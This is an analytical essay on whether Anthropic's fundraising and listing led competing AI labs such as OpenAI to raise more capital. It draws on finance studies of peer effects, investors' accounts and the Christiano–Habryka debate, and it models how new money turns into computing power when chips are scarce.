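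The effect can also reverse. For fewer than 10% of companies, sales tended to fall when their peers' sales rose. These companies generally invested more after a misleading fall in their peers' prices, although the result was not always statistically significant. If investors think Anthropic won most of its customers from OpenAI, a higher price for Anthropic is bad news for OpenAI.

### Whether the price falls were really unrelated to the business

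Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, cast doubt on this way of finding noise by showing that the standard calculation of forced sales accidentally includes the share's own return in the same quarter. This can happen if the formula values the hypothetical sales at the old share price and total trading at the new one. Suppose funds would have to sell $10 million of a company's shares at the old price of $10, and 10 million shares change hands during the quarter. If the price stays at $10, trading is worth $100 million and forced sales are 10% of it. If bad news cuts the price to $8, trading is worth $80 million and the figure rises to 12.5%, so the effect of the news is wrongly counted as forced selling.

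When Wardlaw removed the return from the calculation, withdrawals barely lowered share prices, and there was no later recovery. Dessaint and colleagues followed the earlier work that popularized this kind of measure, so the criticism probably applies to their study. If it does, some managers who cut investment were responding sensibly to bad news about their industry. The comparison between divisions uses the same measure and has the same weakness, because a conglomerate would also give less capital to a division whose industry really was in trouble.

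Berger (2019) raises a different objection. She reproduces the usual finding that forced selling affects companies' investment, share issues and payouts to shareholders, but argues that it results from selection bias. The companies that seem to have suffered a random shock may already have differed from the others. Neither criticism refutes the logic of using noise to isolate a signal, but the 4.3% estimate may be wrong.

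### Why rivals can lose value and still raise more

A listing can also hurt competitors. Aghamolla and Thakor cite three earlier studies, including Hsu, Reed and Rocholl (2010), which found that new listings lowered the share prices, market shares and operating performance of companies already in the industry. This may seem to conflict with Aghamolla and Thakor's own finding that competitors respond by raising money.

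Chemmanur and He's *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision* (2011) models two competing companies that each decide whether to list. In their model, listing gives a company cheaper capital and lets it take market share from a competitor that stays private. One company's listing therefore lowers the competitor's value if the competitor does nothing, and also gives the competitor more reason to raise money itself.

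A company's value can fall even as it raises more capital. Suppose a rival worth $100 billion plans to raise $10 billion. After Anthropic lists, investors think the rival is worth only $90 billion, but it now needs $20 billion to keep up and raises that amount. Its owners have lost $10 billion, while the company has raised twice as much as planned. Its post-money valuation is $110 billion in both cases, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss both changes.

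Hsu, Reed and Rocholl measured harm to companies that had already listed, while Aghamolla and Thakor followed private companies that could still list. Some of the harm may come from worsening industry conditions rather than the listing, since companies may choose to list just before their industry's prospects get worse. According to Aghamolla and Thakor, a 2020 study by Spiegel and Tookes found that both the listing and changes in industry conditions contributed to rivals' later decline, with stronger evidence for industry conditions.

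The autumn fall in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares therefore doesn't by itself show that they will raise less, and the same is true of OpenAI's lower price in November. A company that has to give up a larger stake for each dollar may raise less, or it may accept the dilution because falling behind would be worse.

### From drug developers to AI labs

Aghamolla and Thakor could separate influence from shared news because they had thousands of companies with different sets of competitors. The leading AI labs nearly all compete with one another, so a study of them would face the reflection problem again. SpaceX is a partial exception, because it competes with Anthropic in AI and with other companies in rockets. If a rocket company's listing had prompted SpaceX to list, and Anthropic had then listed sooner, news about AI would be unlikely to explain the whole sequence. However, this would be only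 one case, compared with 237 in Aghamolla and Thakor's study.

The labs also share many of their investors. Dessaint and colleagues found that companies responded less to noise in their peers' prices when the same mutual funds owned both, probably because shared owners help managers understand why a price has moved. Each standard deviation of extra overlap reduced the response by about a quarter, relative to companies with no overlap. Funds that own stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI have probably seen both companies' figures, so a published valuation should surprise them less than it would an outsider. However, Aghamolla and Thakor's results held after controlling for which venture firms owned each company, and shared owners would do little to weaken an effect that comes from rivalry.

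A drug developer that raises money can usually buy more laboratory work without making it scarce for others, but AI labs need chips that only a few companies make. If Anthropic spends its new capital on computing while supply is limited, prices rise and OpenAI needs more money to do the same amount of research. OpenAI's fundraising could then increase even if investors learned nothing new from Anthropic's fundraising and research progressed no further. If OpenAI couldn't get the chips at any price, it would have less use for new capital, and its fundraising might fall.

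The largest difference is the size of the listings. The median drug developer in the study raised $61.1 million by listing, while Anthropic raised about 1,900 times as much. At that median size, 237 listings would total about $14.5 billion, less than a quarter of Series H. A drug developer's listing leaves plenty of money for its competitors, so the study would probably not detect the crowding out that a listing as large as Anthropic's might cause.

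Most of this research also concerns listed companies' spending or private companies' decisions to list. *Do Stock Prices Affect Corporate Investment?*, socialscience.international's summary of the work on noisy prices, describes extending the same logic to start-ups and venture capital as conjecture. For two private labs, the most relevant estimate is still that drug developers became about a tenth more likely to raise a large venture round after a competitor raised one, though this estimate is also among the least certain.

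## What insiders, investors and critics say would have happened otherwise

People who founded, financed or turned down the leading labs have guessed at what would have happened otherwise. They know things that aren't in funding records, but most of them have money or a reputation at stake.

### Whether Anthropic would have found the money anyway

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first round in 2021. He has since argued that not investing would have changed little, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that without his investment, venture firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation, as they did with several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff.

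Tallinn has an obvious interest in this being true. His round valued Anthropic at $461 million, and the company listed at more than 3,000 times that valuation, though the value of each of his shares rose by less because later rounds created new shares. He says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe.

Anj Midha, another early investor, remembers 2021 differently. He introduced Anthropic's founders to 22 venture firms, and 21 turned them down, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of the same interview, adds that most of the firms asked what GPT-3 was (OpenAI's main language model at the time) and that the founders cut their target from $500 million to $100 million. The summary is unreliable on details, since it credits Amazon with helping to close the round, but Amazon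 first invested in 2023. Midha also has a stake in this account, because more rejections make his decision to invest look more perceptive.

Tallinn is probably right about the years after ChatGPT and too confident about 2021. He believes that Anthropic's founders did not want venture investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. That may be true, but they probably would not have met 22 firms if they had ruled out venture money. His comparison with other OpenAI offshoots is also weak for 2021, because SSI and Thinking Machines raised their billions after ChatGPT's success had shown investors that language models could sell. Some investors hesitated even then. One venture investor told The Full Ratchet that missing Anthropic was his firm's most painful mistake. The firm had met Dario Amodei when the company was raising money at a valuation of about $4 billion.

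Even if Tallinn is right about both, he has shown only that Anthropic would have existed without his cheque. A venture firm that paid a higher price for the first round would have given OpenAI's investors at least as strong a signal as he did. His argument would hold even if Anthropic's later rounds had brought its rivals tens of billions of dollars.

In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. His worry was about the founding of Anthropic, not the effect of its valuation on investors.

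### One investor's refusal and everyone's

Tallinn also concedes that his critics have a fair point under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the way they do. Someone else may take Tallinn's place if he alone refuses to invest, but a lab that depends on investors with similar worries may struggle to start if they all refuse. Tallinn notes that his own policy had in practice coincided with those of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn helped to found. The same distinction applies to whether one lab or every lab hides its valuation.

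Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively about decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn cited this refusal when making the concession, but Dai does not accept the reasoning. He suspects that people's decisions are too loosely connected for one person's choice to represent many others'. He refused because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

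Dai has no shares to defend, and he says he doesn't regret giving up the profit, partly because he finds it hard to identify causes that he is confident would do more good than harm. His reasons don't depend on the size of any effect on rivals, so he could be right to refuse even if OpenAI would have raised the same amount.

Dai and Tallinn agree that people can learn something about a company from who invests in it. Tallinn says he paused before investing to consider whether it would signal approval. He thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having backers who shared the founders' concerns helped Anthropic hire its first staff.

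### Donors who stayed out of OpenAI

A safety mission may bring money into advanced AI from people who would otherwise have stayed out. Semafor reports that Tallinn, for example, offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met Amodei regularly while Amodei worked there, but never put money into OpenAI. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch at once.

The other investors in the first round also look more like donors than typical venture firms. EA Forum lists Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. If most of the 21 venture firms declined because they didn't understand the technology, the investors who remained did understand it, and several of them cared about its dangers.

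Some of Anthropic's investors had funded AI before. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, has invested in about half a dozen labs doing fundamental AI research. He backed teams he thought were likely to be safer, and he also wanted a say at labs he feared would take too much risk. So Anthropic's mission may have affected which lab he funded more than whether he invested in AI at all.

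Anthropic's first two rounds, which drew mainly on people close to the safety movement, raised $704 million. That is about 0.6% of what the company raised in its eight lettered rounds, but it paid for the first years, when few others would fund the company. Without that money, Anthropic might have had no Claude to show investors in 2023.

Critics see a pattern in which founders' concern about safety attracts a lab's first staff and money, and a large technology company then funds its later work. Safety-minded backers helped to fund DeepMind, which Google then bought. Distrust of Google's control over DeepMind helped to inspire OpenAI, which later took billions from Microsoft. Distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic, which took billions from Amazon. If the critics are right, the safety mission helped rivals by helping to create them. But three companies are a small sample, and founders who wanted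 to build powerful AI might have attracted their first donors with some other cause.

Holden Karnofsky supported OpenAI as a grantmaker while it was a nonprofit. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* cites both facts in its criticism of how the company describes its links to effective altruism, the movement to which many of its early backers belonged. Karnofsky has publicly defended Anthropic's approach. He may be right, but his job and marriage mean that he isn't judging the company as an outsider.

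It is harder to argue that the mission made AI respectable to venture firms. Tallinn thinks such investors dismiss the dangers of AI because they almost never consider that a start-up might do more harm than good. If he is right, few of them had a moral objection to funding OpenAI that Anthropic could have removed.

Some early backers also thought they were funding something more cautious. Moskovitz believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, and others who spoke to Amodei understood that it would release only models that competitors had already matched. Some employees later said this described the company's priorities at the time and was never a commitment. In 2022 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic should not try to build excitement about giant models. A year later the company was telling investors that the leaders would soon be too far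 ahead to catch. Some of its first backers might not have invested if they had expected that pitch.

### What critics say about capital

Much of the criticism of Anthropic could be true even if the company had no effect on how much money OpenAI raised. Critics say that the trust meant to oversee Anthropic is too weak, that the company lobbied against strong safety laws and that it quietly loosened its own safety rules.

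Critics' most specific claim about capital is that, before Anthropic existed, OpenAI might have run short of computing power, and perhaps given up, if safety-minded researchers had refused to build models like GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei and several of his future Anthropic co-founders helped build both. The journalist Karen Hao reports that in April 2019 a small group from OpenAI showed Bill Gates an improved GPT-2, which softened his resistance enough for Microsoft to make its first investment of $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft also supplied the 10,000 chips on which Amodei wanted to train GPT-3.

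An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has called Hao an unreliable source on the company and rejected this whole line of criticism, though he has his own career to defend. Even if Hao's account is accurate, a demonstration of OpenAI's own technology persuaded Microsoft before Anthropic had sold any shares.

According to the same account, GPT-3 excited researchers at Google and Meta in 2020, but their executives would not commit large sums to language models until after ChatGPT. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for, and that investors there began committing money once it was clear from ChatGPT that it could be profitable. This is good evidence that the people who built GPT-3 and ChatGPT accelerated the field. It is also evidence against fundraising as the main cause, because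 the executives who held back after GPT-3 changed course in response to a product.

Critics also argue that the need to raise money shaped Anthropic's conduct. When Anthropic was considering investment from the Gulf states, Amodei wrote to staff that potential investors in future rounds would gain some soft power over the company. He thought Anthropic could still raise many billions without giving in to them. Critics doubt that. They believe Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, influenced the company's lobbying on a California safety bill in 2024.

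If Amazon did so, the effect on rivals would be indirect. Weaker regulation lowers costs for every lab, so it could also make OpenAI a better investment. That effect would depend on how much Anthropic's lobbying changed regulation, regardless of what OpenAI's investors thought of Anthropic's valuation.

### Anthropic's case for the frontier

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it was founded in the belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that it was not confident this would go well. It added to its earlier case for building large models, arguing that the most serious safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models.

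In 2023, Amodei gave a US Senate subcommittee three reasons for building AI: it could bring enormous benefits, the best protections against powerful AI often need powerful AI themselves, and America would hand the technology to adversaries by giving it up. Only the third reason depends on the assumption that somebody else would build it anyway.

Defenders outside the company add that if cautious people leave the frontier, less cautious researchers will remain. They think this would do more harm than a small delay in AI development would do good. Their argument depends on the delay being small. If Anthropic's fundraising brought its rivals a lot of money, its absence from the frontier would have delayed development more than they assume.

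Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem, saying it had to avoid letting safety-motivated research speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had therefore withheld the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the boom began anyway. If Claude would have had the same effect, Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by roughly half a year. However, investors learned about Anthropic's later plans in private, and a policy of withholding models doesn't limit what a company tells investors.

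### Excitement that arrives early

News that excites investors about AI may only lead them to invest earlier, if they would eventually have become excited anyway. In early 2023, two people who know the field well argued about whether ChatGPT had this effect.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Critics said RLHF had made AI easier to sell and so had sped up dangerous progress. Christiano replied that other people would have developed it by the time it mattered commercially. He also argued that holding back useful AI leads people to underestimate it for longer, so progress is slower at first and then faster when they notice. He thought this catching up cancels most of the benefit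 of the delay.

Oliver Habryka, who had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of new investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought it was wrong to count this as money that would never have been invested otherwise. He argued that the public had underestimated language models and that the release of GPT-4 would soon have corrected that. He suggested asking instead how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

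Suppose OpenAI would have raised $10 billion in January 2027, but news of Anthropic's valuation leads it to raise the money in July 2026 instead. A study of funding records that ends in December 2026 would attribute the $10 billion to the news, while one that runs to the end of 2027 would find that the news added nothing to the total, even though OpenAI had the money six months earlier.

The two men's estimates became closer once they compared assumptions. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that it could easily have been 50% higher or lower. He attributed half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, to whether new products succeeded, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount. Christiano accepted that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment was plausible. He thought it might bring very powerful AI forward by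 one or two weeks if the increase lasted, and by less than a week if it lasted only one year.

Christiano had first objected that if people credited every notable event with so much influence, the total would far exceed the variation that there was to explain. He then noticed that independent influences do not simply add up. If 100 separate causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, their combined standard deviation is

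√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

and not $1 trillion. The same is true of Anthropic. Its fundraising could have moved rivals' capital by several billion dollars while remaining one influence among many.

| What would be missing | Who made the estimate | How much later powerful AI, or a product like ChatGPT, would come |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI itself | A critic of Anthropic's founders | At least a few years (for the product) |
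| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | Perhaps a few days |

These estimates are all guesses. Habryka's is higher than Christiano's mainly because Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into building very powerful AI than most AI investment does, and because he feared a race between more companies. Christiano was judging the effects of his own work and later became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The estimate of a few years covers a whole company at a time when few others wanted to build such models, so it can be reasonable even if Christiano is right about ChatGPT.

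AI venture funding rose 2.8-fold over a year, or about 2% a week, which gives a rough idea of what a similar shift would mean in 2026. If Anthropic's fundraising raised the total by 5%, funding reached that level about two and a half weeks earlier than it otherwise would have. If the whole growth path has moved forward, funding stays 5% higher than it would otherwise have been for as long as it keeps growing at that rate, but if investors have only a fixed sum for AI, the extra money is offset by lower funding later. A slump in rivals' fundraising after a few unusually good months would suggest that the sum is fixed, though rising interest rates could also cause one.

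### From more money to faster AI

Money speeds up research only if a lab can buy something useful with it. StationLM describes Anthropic as held back by the same shortage of memory chips as other labs. When every lab wants the same chips, part of any new capital goes toward paying higher prices for them.

How much depends on the elasticity of supply, written ε, which is the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1%. If labs spend all of their extra money on computing, the amount they get grows in proportion to

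spending^(ε/(1 + ε))

The table applies this to a 10% rise in all labs' spending. The elasticities are illustrative.

| Elasticity of supply (ε) | Extra computing | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra supply) | 0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 1.9% |

Supply is likely to be near the top of the table over a few months, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, but it should move down over several years. Critics of the labs point out that Microsoft built more data centres to serve OpenAI and that Nvidia expanded production after a shortage. High prices pay for that expansion, so capital that mostly raises prices in 2026 may still lead to more computing capacity in 2029.

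While supply is fixed, new money changes which lab gets the chips. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each spend $50 billion on a fixed supply of 100 units of computing, so each gets 50. If investors then give OpenAI another $10 billion for chips because of Anthropic's valuation, OpenAI gets 60/110 of the supply, or 54.5 units, and Anthropic gets 45.5. The two labs together can do no more research than before, so the shift should matter little to someone worried about the overall pace of AI, though it would concern anyone who wants the more careful lab to stay ahead.

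Some labs may also use their chips badly. According to Podcast Digest, Midha describes a "GPU wastage bubble", in which each lab runs its own computing like a private generator at half capacity, while older chips sit idle because they don't suit newer work. If he is right, labs could do more research without raising more money. Midha's new company, AMP, aims to coordinate computing between labs, so he would profit if labs agreed with him.

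Skilled staff are scarce as well. In the 2023 debate, another participant doubted that a large technology company could quickly start spending $50 billion a year on AI. At an average salary of $300,000, and with $2 spent on equipment for every $1 of pay, it would have to employ about 55,000 people. By 2026 four companies were planning to spend an average of over $180 billion each, mostly on equipment, so the assumed ratio was wrong. But staff are still a constraint, because companies can raise researchers' pay much faster than universities can train new researchers. StationLM describes Meta as bidding aggressively for AI staff, but a researcher who moves there from OpenAI for higher pay doesn't add to the number of people doing the work.

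Scarcity also weakens the argument for spending early. Some at OpenAI, including Christiano, thought that using more computing power sooner would prevent a hardware overhang, in which unused computing power builds up and could later allow a sudden and dangerous jump in AI ability. Critics reply that buying chips leads suppliers to make more, so the unused stock doesn't shrink as planned. A lab that buys chips during a shortage can leave fewer for everyone else that year while also helping to pay for the factories that will make later chips.
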